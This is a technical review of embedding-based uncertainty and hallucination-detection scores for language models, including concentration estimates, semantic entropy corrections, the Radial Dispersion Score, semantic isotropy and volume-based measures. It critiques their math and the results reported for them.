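The paper's word-embedding experiment has the same problem. Jabbar and colleagues took 100-dimensional unit vectors for 42,411 words from online newsgroup posts, sorted them into 20 clusters of 446 to 3,455 words, and estimated κ² for each cluster with three terms of the series. Maximum likelihood gave a higher value in every cluster, by 3.4% to 23.6%, and they concluded that their own estimates were very likely closer to the truth.

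The missing terms explain almost all of this gap. In the cluster with the largest difference, maximum likelihood gives an A² of about 0.41. At that value, three terms add up to only about 81% of κ², which alone would put maximum likelihood 23% above the series. The small-sample bias with 446 words is less than 1%, so the large error in this experiment is in the new estimate, not in maximum likelihood.

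### Applying the series to ten answers

For a typical encoder, the shortfall is easy to calculate. In high dimensions, κ is close to dA/(1 − A²), and squaring this gives

κ² ≈ d²(A² + 2A⁴ + 3A⁶ + 4A⁸ + 5A¹⁰ + …).

With ten answers, the series stops after the A¹⁰ term. The share of κ² that it recovers falls quickly as the answers become more alike:

| A² | Share of κ² in the first five terms |
|---|---|
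| 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.90 | 11% |

At A² = 0.75, taking the square root of the expected estimate gives a κ of about 2,420 when the true value is 3,540. The error is −32%, compared with +13% for maximum likelihood. This makes the method a poor choice for encoders that give most answers high cosines, such as e5-large-v2, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used.

### The mean cosine is already unbiased

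The first term of the series uses the mean cosine over distinct pairs, (N·R̄² − 1)/(N − 1). That mean is an unbiased estimate of A² because it leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which would push it upwards. This holds for any distribution, not only von Mises–Fisher, as long as the answers are independent draws from the same model with the same prompt and settings.

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they measured how consistently nerve cells fire at one phase of a brain rhythm, where each phase is an angle on a circle. Some cells fire far more often than others, and Vinck, van Wingerden and colleagues (2010), in *The pairwise phase consistency*, showed that R̄ made cells with few recorded spikes look more consistent. They proposed the mean pairwise cosine instead. In recordings from rats, the average of this measure was the same with 10 spikes per cell as with 200. They also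 point out that the bias of R̄ depends on the shape of the distribution, so any correction to R̄ has to assume a shape. But the bias of R̄² depends only on A and N.

The overestimate is largest where consistency is low. *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential* used recordings from two monkeys, with 20 to 30 trials per condition, and found that R̄² and the mean pairwise cosine were very similar except when the cosine was close to 0.

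Anyone who still needs κ can compute it from the mean cosine instead of R̄². For the four Canberra answers, the mean cosine is 0.75, which gives a κ of 3,540 instead of 4,919. For ten random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the mean cosine is negative about half the time, and κ is then set to 0. Over all such samples, the estimate averages about 30, compared with 360 for maximum likelihood. A little bias remains, as the theorem requires, because negative values are raised to 0 while positive ones are unchanged.

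Two of the five scores compared earlier, the mean cosine and the semantic embedding uncertainty of Grewal and colleagues, already include this correction. EigenEmbed, which is 1 − R̄², comes out at (N − 1)/N times its true value, which is 10% too low with ten answers.

### When the bias matters

The bias has no effect on ranking, and so none on AUROC, if every prompt has the same number of answers.

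The ranking of prompts by R̄² can change if N varies between them, for example because a program discards empty answers. Suppose one prompt has an A² of 0.75 and five usable answers, and another has an A² of 0.77 and ten. Their expected values of R̄² are 0.800 and 0.793, so the less consistent prompt looks more consistent. The mean cosine avoids this error on average.

This bias also affects comparisons between studies. For the same model, prompt and encoder, κ could be 4,580 in a study with five answers per prompt and 4,000 in a study with ten. Claims about a single value of κ need even more care, because ten directions with no agreement can produce a κ of several hundred.

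Overestimating concentration also makes the entropy of the fitted distribution too low. In high dimensions, the error is about (d/2)·log(N/(N − 1)). With ten answers and 1,024 dimensions, that is about 54 in natural-log units, whatever the true spread. The error cancels when a researcher compares prompts with the same N, but it remains in a sum of entropies such as the one Mei and colleagues use for video models.

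Removing the bias doesn't make ten answers more informative. Vinck and colleagues found that with fewer than ten observations, the pairwise measure varied more between samples than R̄² did. This follows from its formula, which multiplies any difference in R̄² by N/(N − 1), or 1.11 for ten answers and 1.25 for five. Differences between prompts grow by the same factor, so when N is fixed, the measure tells prompts apart as well as R̄² does.

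A larger source of error is that a small sample can miss a rare answer. Suppose a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with cosines of 0.95 within a meaning and 0.68 between them. The true A² is about 0.90. However, the second meaning never appears in 35% of samples of ten, and the mean cosine in those samples is 0.95. It appears once in another 39%, where the mean cosine is about 0.90. The estimate is right on average, but a user with only one sample can't tell which case applies.

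### Semantic entropy is too low for a related reason

Missing a rare meaning also lowers discrete semantic entropy, because a meaning that doesn't appear in the sample counts as having zero probability. If a model chose evenly among ten meanings, its true entropy would be log 10, or 2.30. Ten answers would show only about 6.5 of those meanings on average, and the average estimate would be 1.77. With more than ten meanings, the true entropy could be higher, but ten answers can't give an estimate above 2.30.

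*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), measured this effect in five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They used semantic entropy from 100 answers as a stand-in for the true value. The usual estimate from ten answers was too low on average.

One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species appear only once, the survey has probably missed others. For language models, let N be the number of sampled answers, k the number of distinct meanings among them, and f₁ the number of meanings that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the coverage of the sample as C = 1 − f₁/N and the total number of meanings as k/C.

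The corrected entropy multiplies each observed share by C, to leave room for unseen meanings, which gives an adjusted share q. It then adds up

−q log q / (1 − (1 − q)^N)

over the observed meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with share q appears at least once in N answers, so rare meanings count for more.

In the Canberra example, one of the four answers is the only one with its meaning, so C is 0.75 and the estimated number of meanings is 2.67. The adjusted shares are 0.5625 and 0.1875, and the entropy estimate rises from 0.56 to 0.89.

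The Good–Turing estimate fails when all the answers differ, because C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore make a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on the entailment model's probabilities. They use the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone when all the answers differ.

The combined method had the lowest mean squared error of the three discrete entropy estimators in all 20 pairings of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the errors fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. On HotpotQA, where questions require several pieces of information, they fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45. The reference value may be slightly low, since even 100 answers can miss rare meanings.

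Unlike the correction to R̄², the Good–Turing correction to entropy can change the ranking of prompts even when N is fixed. If ten answers to one prompt split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69 before and after the correction. If ten answers to another prompt split eight, one and one among three meanings, the correction raises the entropy from 0.64 to 1.00, so the second prompt then ranks above the first.

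McCabe and colleagues found that the new ranking detected wrong answers better than the rankings from the other semantic entropy estimators, including the one that uses the model's own probabilities. Two estimates of the number of meanings, their combined estimate and the entailment-based estimate on its own, did even better without any entropy calculation.

The correction assumes that the answers are grouped correctly. If the entailment model splits wordings of the same answer into separate groups, the correction can count the extra groups as evidence of unseen meanings and raise the entropy further.

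## The Radial Dispersion Score: adding up distances from the average answer

In December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the Radial Dispersion Score, which adds up the distances from each answer's embedding to the centroid. Unlike κ or the mean cosine, it isn't a function of R̄, so it can rank prompts differently than they do. In their tests the gain was small, and some of it may come from the orientation of the encoder's coordinate axes.

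### How the score works

For answers with embeddings u₁, …, u_N and centroid ū, the score is

RDS = ‖u₁ − ū‖₁ + … + ‖u_N − ū‖₁.

The subscript 1 stands for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. A difference of 3 in one coordinate and 4 in another gives an ℓ1 distance of 7, whereas the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 5.

The Canberra example gives only cosines, which determine Euclidean distances but not ℓ1 distances, so we can compute only a Euclidean version of the score. The distances from the centroid are 0.335 for each paraphrase and 0.642 for the Sydney answer, a total of 1.65. Four answers with a cosine of 0.75 between every pair have the same R̄, but their distances are all 0.433 and the total is 1.73. The set with the Sydney answer scores lower because the score doesn't square the distances, which would give a distant answer more weight.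 Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the ℓ1 distance partly because it responds more strongly to large deviations, but it responds less strongly than squared distances do.

A weighted version of the score can be used when token probabilities are available. It gives each answer a weight pᵢ based on its average log-probability per token, scales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them for both the centroid and the sum of distances. Sampling already makes probable answers appear more often, so the weights count probability a second time, and the weighted score describes a more concentrated distribution than the one the model samples from.

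A program can also choose among the answers by picking the one closest to the centroid. With Euclidean distances, this is the answer with the highest average cosine to the others. In the Canberra example, it would be one of the paraphrases.

### The trace score and the original EigenScore

The closest competing measure is EigenEmbed, the average squared Euclidean distance from the centroid. It equals 1 − R̄², which is also the trace of the embeddings' covariance matrix (the sum of the coordinates' variances). Nguyen and colleagues present it as an existing method, EigenScore, applied to an external encoder, but the original EigenScore uses a different formula.

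Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, take vectors from inside the answering model, at the last token of each answer and in a middle layer. They build a K by K covariance matrix Σ for the K answers and compute

EigenScore = (1/K) · log det(Σ + 0.001·I).

The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, so the score is the average of their logarithms. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues chose the logarithm because the entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on the log-determinant of its covariance. The small added term keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical.

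The trace and log-determinant formulas can disagree. In the earlier example, one set of ten answers splits into two camps, and the other has a cosine of 0.8 between every pair. The trace score is 0.18 for both sets, but applying the log-determinant formula to their tables of cosines gives about −2.1 for the two camps and −1.2 for the evenly spread answers. The original method also subtracts each vector's own average coordinate instead of the centroid. For unit vectors, the trace of the resulting matrix would usually be close to K, however far apart the answers were.

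Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with ten answers from three models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. It beat the average word overlap between answers by up to 5.6 AUROC points on one set of questions and 8.9 on another. EigenScore needs access to the model's internal states, which most commercial services don't provide.

### A small margin over the trace

Nguyen and colleagues tested their score on science questions (SciQ and GPQA) and arithmetic (SVAMP and a set called Arithmetics). Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave ten answers per question, and the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedded them. A separate low-temperature answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly in arithmetic, or had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3 in science. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

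| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 69.7 |
| Trace (EigenEmbed) | 77.6 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | 78.2 |
| Radial Dispersion Score (ℓ1) | 78.9 |
| Weighted Radial Dispersion Score | 79.7 |

The new score beats semantic entropy by 9.2 points, but the trace accounts for 7.9 of them. Leaving out the squares adds 0.6 points, switching to ℓ1 distance adds 0.7, and weighting adds 0.8. Weighting uses token probabilities, which the trace doesn't, so a fairer comparison would weight the trace as well.

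The order of the scores also depends on the number of answers. With one of the models, Falcon3-7B, the AUROCs were:

| Answers per question | GPQA: trace | GPQA: RDS | GPQA: weighted | SVAMP: trace | SVAMP: RDS | SVAMP: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.918 |
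| 40 | 0.636 | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.934 |

With five answers, the trace did better on both sets. With twenty or forty, the new score led by about 3 points on GPQA, though that set is small. On SVAMP, where answers are numbers, a program can count how many agree. That count did better than the unweighted score with 5, 20 and 40 answers, and slightly worse with 10.

Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, found a similar overlap between scores for generated videos. With four videos for each of 250 captions, inverse concentration, pairwise distance, embedding variance and closeness to the centroid behaved almost like rescaled versions of one another. They concluded that another score of this kind would add little.

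### Does the score detect opposed clusters?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their score helps most when answers form tight clusters in opposite directions. The embeddings then cancel, so the centroid approaches zero and the trace approaches its maximum of 1. They write that the trace "rapidly saturates" here, while their score keeps growing with the angle between the clusters.

The geometry doesn't support this. If two equal, tight clusters are separated by an angle θ, every answer is at a Euclidean distance of sin(θ/2) from the centroid, so the trace is sin²(θ/2) and the sum of distances is N·sin(θ/2). As θ grows from 160° to 180°, the trace rises by 3% and the sum by only 1.5%. The ℓ1 score also rises by 1.5% if the clusters move apart symmetrically, because the line between them keeps its direction.

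Once the centroid is at zero, every answer has a Euclidean distance of exactly 1, and the Euclidean sum is N for any arrangement. The ℓ1 score can still vary, but only because of how the embeddings lie relative to the coordinate axes. This is easy to see with ten answers in two dimensions:

| Arrangement | Euclidean sum | ℓ1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers at (1, 0) and five at (−1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
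| The same two clusters, turned by 45° | 10 | 14.1 |
| Ten answers evenly spaced round the circle, one at (1, 0) | 10 | 12.6 |

The first two rows have the same cosines. Two clusters can score lower or higher than ten answers that all point in different directions, depending on the orientation.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the score is never lower than the trace and is at least √N when the centroid is zero. A constant could satisfy the same lower bound, so the proof does not establish how sensitive the score is.

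Such cancellation should also be rare. Nguyen and colleagues show that the centroid is zero only when the average pairwise cosine is −1/(N − 1), or −0.11 for ten answers. Answers to one question share a topic and much of their wording, so their cosines are usually positive even when the answers contradict each other.

The earlier pair of examples with R̄² = 0.82 is a more realistic test. Every answer is 0.424 from the centroid in both the two camps and the even scatter, so each set has a Euclidean sum of 4.24. Any difference in their ℓ1 scores would again come from the axes.

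Roy and colleagues tried measuring structure directly, using artificial sets of four embeddings. To detect a single outlier, they measured how far the most isolated embedding stood out from the next most isolated one. This measure identified sets with one outlier perfectly (AUROC 1.00), while inverse concentration scored 0.35. Their measure for detecting two separate pairs scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so two groups are difficult to detect from four samples even with a measure designed to do it.

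### The coordinate axes and the number of answers

Rotating an embedding space changes the coordinates but preserves all lengths and cosines, so a training objective based on cosine similarity doesn't favor any particular set of axes. Two encoders could assign the same similarity to every pair of texts and still produce different Radial Dispersion Scores and rank prompts differently.

A vector's ℓ1 length can depend heavily on its direction. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 384-dimensional embedding space, a vector of Euclidean length 1 that lies along one axis has an ℓ1 length of 1. If all its coordinates are equal in size, each is 1/√384 and the ℓ1 length is √384, or about 19.6.

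Vectors rarely come near either extreme. A random unit vector in 384 dimensions has an ℓ1 length of about 15.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. If the differences between answers pointed in random directions, the ℓ1 and Euclidean scores would rank prompts almost identically. But real differences aren't random, and an encoder may use a few coordinates much more than the rest, so the 0.7-point gain could partly come from how one encoder's axes happen to be oriented. Rotating the embeddings at random and recomputing the AUROC would test this.

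The unweighted score also grows with N because it is a sum. Ten answers at an average distance of 0.30 score 3.0, while eight answers that are more widely scattered, at an average distance of 0.36, score 2.9. Dividing by N fixes this but leaves a small-sample bias about half as large as the trace's. In high dimensions, the mean Euclidean distance is about 5% too low with ten answers and 11% too low with five.

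### A test on omnimodal models

Ghinassi and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the average distance, which is a Euclidean version of this score. It doesn't depend on the axes or grow with N. Their October 2026 test covered two omnimodal models, which accept combinations of text, images, audio and video. The table compares the distance with self-consistency, the share of the six answers that belong to the largest group of answers with the same meaning.

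| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: distance | Gemini: self-consistency | MiniCPM-o 4.5: distance | MiniCPM: self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.665 | 0.451 | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| Images | 0.617 | 0.723 | 0.596 | 0.676 |
| Audio and images, multiple choice | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.546 |
| Audio and images, open answer | 0.589 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.656 |

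The distance score has a higher average than self-consistency with Gemini only because self-consistency fails on audio. With MiniCPM, the distance score is lower in every row, and it is no better than guessing on questions that combine sound and images.

Distances can still add information to a count of agreeing answers. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same level of agreement, the distance score had an AUROC on audio questions of 0.751 for Gemini and 0.639 for MiniCPM. On the combined questions, it was close to 0.5 for both models.

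### A test on medical images

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight methods, including the ℓ1 Radial Dispersion Score. Twelve models that accept images answered 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, ten times for each ordering of the options. The Radial Dispersion Score and the trace never differed by more than half a point of AUROC. Averaged over the models, they scored 57.6 and 57.7, compared with 59.3 for semantic entropy over the chosen options. The probability that the model gave to its chosen letter did best, at 62.2, and needs only one answer.

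The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between the two formulas. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder from the original test, the Radial Dispersion Score was between 49 and 51 for nine of the twelve models and averaged 51.1. A biomedical encoder raised the average to 57.5. Judging by its name, that encoder was also trained on several entailment datasets, so the gain may come as much from learning to tell agreement from conflict as from medical vocabulary.

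The Radial Dispersion Score had a lower calibration error than the trace for all twelve models, probably more because of its scale than because it carries extra information. Fazla and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the Radial Dispersion Score gives higher uncertainty because it uses unsquared distances, while the trace uses squared ones. When the trace is at a quarter of its maximum, the Radial Dispersion Score is at about half. The models answered only 34% to 47% of the questions correctly, so higher uncertainty matched their accuracy better.

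Every method did poorly where the models were weakest. The most accurate model answered 69% of MRI questions correctly but only 32% of those on tissue slides, where the AUROC of the Radial Dispersion Score was below 60. Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which lowered accuracy by 12 to 33 points. Average uncertainty rarely rose to match, and it fell for some combinations of model and method.

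## Semantic isotropy: scoring long answers by the spectrum of their similarities

Most tests of the scores described so far used short answers, which are either right or wrong. A 500-word biography contains dozens of claims, and checking each one against a source takes many calls to a language model. In *Embedding Trust*, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026) propose semantic isotropy, a first check that takes less computation and uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix instead of its average entry. They released the method in October 2025 and published an extended version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

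### From the Gram matrix to a score

The calculation starts by dividing the Gram matrix of the N answers by N. The diagonal entries then sum to 1, and so do the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, none of which is negative. Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of N perpendicular directions. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

score = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λ_N log λ_N) / log N.

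If all the embeddings point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 0. If they are all at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the score is 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues call embeddings at right angles isotropic. Here the word describes the answers to one prompt, whereas anisotropy is a property of a whole embedding space.

The entropy would equal discrete semantic entropy if answers with the same meaning had identical embeddings and answers with different meanings had embeddings at right angles. The non-zero eigenvalues would then be the shares of answers with each meaning. For the Canberra question, both entropies would be 0.56.

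Real encoders don't behave like this. With the cosines assumed earlier for the Canberra answers, the eigenvalues are 0.82, 0.13, 0.025 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.61. This is close to 0.56 only because two errors nearly cancel. The Sydney answer's cosine of 0.6 with the others lowers the entropy, and the paraphrases' different wording raises it.

Reversing the direction of an embedding does not change the eigenvalues, so two tight clusters pointing in exactly opposite directions would score 0, the value for perfect agreement. R̄ could also be 0 for these clusters, but for R̄ that value indicates maximum spread. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method would probably fail on answers that contradict each other in this way, but they expect such cases to be very rare in long texts.

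### What the eigenvalues add to an average cosine

When every pair of answers has the same cosine ρ, the eigenvalues have a simple formula. The Gram matrix is (1 − ρ) times the identity matrix plus ρ times a matrix of ones. After division by N, there is

- one eigenvalue of (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, for the direction the answers share, and
- N − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − ρ)/N, for the differences between them.

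With ten answers, the score is about 0.12 at ρ = 0.95 and about 0.94 at ρ = 0.20. It falls steadily as ρ rises from 0 to 1, so for evenly spaced answers it ranks prompts the same way the mean cosine does. The two scores can rank prompts differently only when some pairs of answers are closer than others.

In the earlier example, ten answers form two camps, with cosines of 0.95 within a camp and 0.68 between camps. The eigenvalues are 0.82, 0.14 and eight of 0.005, and the score is 0.28. If all ten answers instead have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the mean cosine is the same and the largest eigenvalue is still 0.82, but the remaining 0.18 is split evenly over the other nine eigenvalues, and the score rises to 0.38.

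Whether this is an improvement depends on what the answers mean. The order is right if the evenly spread answers make ten different claims, since a model that gives ten claims is less certain than one that alternates between two. But the order is wrong if the answers are ten loose rewordings of one fact, because the model with two conflicting answers gets the lower score.

Small differences in wording also have a large effect on the entropy when answers are very similar. At ρ = 0.95, the nine small eigenvalues add up to 4.5% of the total but contribute 84% of the entropy.

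### Dividing by log N does not remove the effect of N

The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make scores from different numbers of answers comparable. If every pair has a cosine of 0.75, the results are:

| Number of answers | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.37 |

As N grows, the score continues to fall slowly towards 1 − ρ, or 0.25. Entropy grows more slowly than log N, so dividing by log N overcorrects. With few answers, the score therefore makes a model look less certain, which is the opposite of the small-sample bias of R̄.

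### How the experiment measured factuality

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked models to write about 500 words on people and other topics with Wikipedia articles. They used 182 names from the biography dataset FactScore-Bio and 1,000 topics from TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini each wrote ten answers per biography and up to 20 per TriviaQA topic at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of about 65,450 answers. The ICML version adds 509 books, with ten summaries of each from Llama and Phi.

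The factuality labels came from Segment-Score, a method developed for this experiment. In a single prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini receives the answer and the Wikipedia article, splits the answer into short segments, and marks each one true or false. The factuality of an answer is the share of its segments marked true. A biography has about 28 segments, compared with about 100 facts under FactScore, an older method that extracts and checks each fact separately.

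The prompt requires the model to mark anything the article doesn't support as false, so a true statement can count as an error if Wikipedia omits it. But one of the prompt's worked examples breaks this rule. It marks as true the statement that people in London speak over 300 languages, which its reference text doesn't mention.

To test the labels, Bhardwaj and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek each label answers on 30 topics per dataset five times. The majority label matched Segment-Score in 76% to 91% of cases. The language models therefore largely agreed on the labels, but the test didn't involve human judges.

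### The results depend on the encoder

Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged the factuality of the answers for each topic, then fitted a straight line predicting that average from the isotropy score. They report R², the share of the variation in factuality that the line explains. The table shows the weakest and strongest of 13 encoders, along with the best of the other uncertainty scores they tested.

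| Topics | Model | Weakest encoder | Strongest encoder | Best rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Biographies | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Biographies | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Biographies | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
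| Books | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Books | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

With a good encoder, semantic isotropy outperforms every other method in all eight settings, often by a wide margin. Semantic entropy explains at most 16% of the variation. LUQ, which uses an entailment model to compare the claims in each answer with the other answers, is the next best method in most settings.

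Bhardwaj and colleagues also write that their score beats every rival with every encoder, but in their own results this is false in four of the eight settings. For Phi on TriviaQA, the score does worse with three encoders than both LUQ and perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words are under the model that wrote them.

It's also hard to know in advance which encoder to use. Qwen 3 8B is the best of the 13 encoders for Llama's book summaries, with an R² of 0.33, and the worst for Llama's TriviaQA answers, with an R² of 0.00. The encoder is in effect the method's only tunable parameter, and choosing it well requires labelled answers. The way an encoder combines its token vectors matters too. Nomic v1, one of the most reliable encoders in the test, gave a weak signal until Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead of taking the last one.

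Noise in the labels probably lowers these R² values. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the same biographies with FactScore, the R² range for Llama rose from 0.43–0.50 to 0.65–0.75. The answers and embeddings hadn't changed, so the labels must account for the difference. LUQ's R² rose too, to 0.66, slightly higher than that of two of the encoders.

They also split topics by whether more than half of their segments were true. The isotropy score separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.95 for Phi's book summaries and 0.90 for Llama's biographies. These values aren't comparable with the AUROCs for short answers, because they concern a topic's average factuality rather than whether one answer is right.

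Part of the signal may come from how well known a topic is. Models have less information about obscure people, so their answers vary more, and these people's shorter Wikipedia articles also support fewer of the claims. Using article length alone as a baseline would show how much the embeddings add.

### Where the signal disappears

The best encoders explain only 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 Mini on TriviaQA topics. Its isotropy scores are lower and vary less than those of the other two models. Its answers are also closer to the requested length. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that its uniform style makes answers look alike even when their content is wrong.

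To investigate, they had GPT-4.1 compare its own answers with those of the smaller models on 50 topics where every model was at most 33% accurate. The summary comparing GPT-4.1 Mini with Llama describes Mini's writing as polished and well structured. It also attributes "high factual accuracy" to Mini, although they had chosen the topics because accuracy was low. Polished writing may therefore mislead a language-model judge as well as an encoder.

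Style can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's biographies gave an R² of up to 0.47. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that ambiguous topic names in TriviaQA may also contribute. In either case, a low score is weak evidence of accuracy when a model writes consistently.

The score also applies to the whole prompt and doesn't locate errors. A single wrong date in a 500-word biography probably changes the embedding very little.

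### How many answers it needs

On the biographies, R² came close to its final level with six to eight answers. *Embedding Trust*, a plain-language post about the paper, reports that R² levels off at about ten. The experiment had only ten answers per biography, so it didn't measure the effect of using more. For most encoders, performance changed little between answers of 125 and 1,000 words.

Scoring 20 answers by semantic isotropy took 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 300 seconds for LUQ, not counting the time to generate the answers.

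### Does the entropy formula matter?

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared four formulas on Phi's TriviaQA answers, using eight encoders. The entropy had an R² of 0.27 to 0.43, averaging 0.31. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared cosines in the Gram matrix, averaged 0.30, and the log-determinant averaged 0.29. The inverse trace, presumably the trace of the inverse matrix, did worst at 0.24.

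The Frobenius norm barely distinguishes the two camps from the even scatter, since the average squared cosine is 0.66 for the camps and 0.64 for the scatter. If the norm predicts factuality almost as well as the entropy, most of the useful information is probably in the overall level of the cosines. The comparison didn't include the plain mean cosine, which would have tested this directly.

The source of the vectors matters far more than the formula. Log-determinants of the encoders' embeddings reached an R² of 0.23 to 0.43, while EigenScore had an R² of 0.00 for the same model and topics. EigenScore is also a log-determinant, but it uses the answering model's internal vectors and centres them differently.

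### Semantic Volume and the smallest eigenvalues

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, treat the embeddings as the edges of a parallelepiped, a slanted box in many dimensions. The determinant of the Gram matrix G is the square of the box's volume. Their score is

log det(G + 10⁻¹⁰·I),

computed after reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions. A larger volume indicates more uncertainty. They apply the score to sampled answers to detect errors and to paraphrases of a question to detect ambiguity.

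The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. As an eigenvalue λ approaches 0, its term in the entropy, −λ log λ, also approaches 0, so the entropy hardly changes. But log λ falls without limit, so the smallest eigenvalue can dominate the log-determinant. The table compares the two scores on invented sets of ten answers, without reducing the dimensions.

| Ten answers | Mean cosine | Semantic isotropy | Log-determinant |
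|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | −12.4 |
| The same, but with two identical answers | 0.80 | 0.36 | −33.2 |
| Two camps (0.95 within, 0.68 between) | 0.80 | 0.28 | −21.5 |
| Every pair at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | −24.7 |

A single repeated answer lowers the log-determinant so much that the second set appears more consistent than the last set, ten answers with cosines of 0.95. The second set's value depends largely on the constant 10⁻¹⁰. With EigenScore's constant of 0.001, the value would be −17.1, and the second set would again appear less consistent than the last.

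Whether the constant is negligible depends on its size relative to the smallest eigenvalue. Li and colleagues argue that it is negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest. They also report that exact repeats are rare in their data, but near repeats produce a milder version of the same effect.

For ambiguous questions, they reduce 20 paraphrases to ten dimensions, so at least ten of the 20 eigenvalues are 0 before they add the constant. These contribute about −230 to every score. This shift doesn't affect the ranking, but it means the score itself can't be read as a volume.

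Li and colleagues also present the score as a measure of differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous distributions, assuming that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. Their proof drops several terms as constants, but these terms depend on the mean and spread of each prompt's embeddings, so they can differ between prompts and change the ranking.

In their test on TriviaQA, with 20 answers per question from a 1-billion-parameter model, Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797 and semantic entropy had 0.739. On SQuAD, with 15 answers, Semantic Volume had 0.688 and semantic entropy had 0.649.

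### Geometric Uncertainty: the volume of a hull

*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the volume that the answers enclose. The method first reduces the number of dimensions and then finds a few archetypes, which are extreme points near the edge of the set of answers. Each archetype is a weighted average of the answers, and the method approximates each answer as a weighted average of the archetypes. The score is the logarithm of the volume of the archetypes' convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all), divided by the hull's number of dimensions.

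If no archetype lies in the flat space through the others, the hull of m + 1 archetypes has the volume

√det(EᵀE) / m!,

where the columns of E are the differences between the first archetype and each of the others. Because it uses differences, the volume doesn't depend on the hull's distance from the origin. Semantic Volume measures its box from the origin, so the direction that all the answers share also affects its value.

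Phillips and colleagues prove that the differential entropy of a distribution within the hull is at most the logarithm of the hull's volume, and reaches that limit only if the distribution is spread evenly over the hull. The hull depends on how far the answers extend, not on how many lie in each part, so a single odd answer can make a consistent model look uncertain. For example, if nine answers give one date and one gives another, and answers with the same date have identical embeddings, the hull is the same as for an even split.

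They also argue that their bound is tighter than Semantic Volume's, because a box built on the same edges has m! times the volume of the hull. If every prompt has the same number of archetypes, this factor shifts the logarithm of every volume equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so any advantage in AUROC must come from other differences between the methods.

Their score also needs a small constant, and they give 10⁻¹² as an example. The constant can matter when the hull has many dimensions. For eleven archetypes with cosines of 0.95 between every pair, the volume is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, less than a third of the constant, so moving the archetypes closer together would hardly lower the score.

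Phillips and colleagues tested four models on five datasets: TriviaQA, ScienceQA, two sets of medical questions, and a set for detecting ambiguous prompts. These are the average AUROCs over the 20 combinations:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geometric Uncertainty (hull volume) | 0.690 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.661 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.638 |

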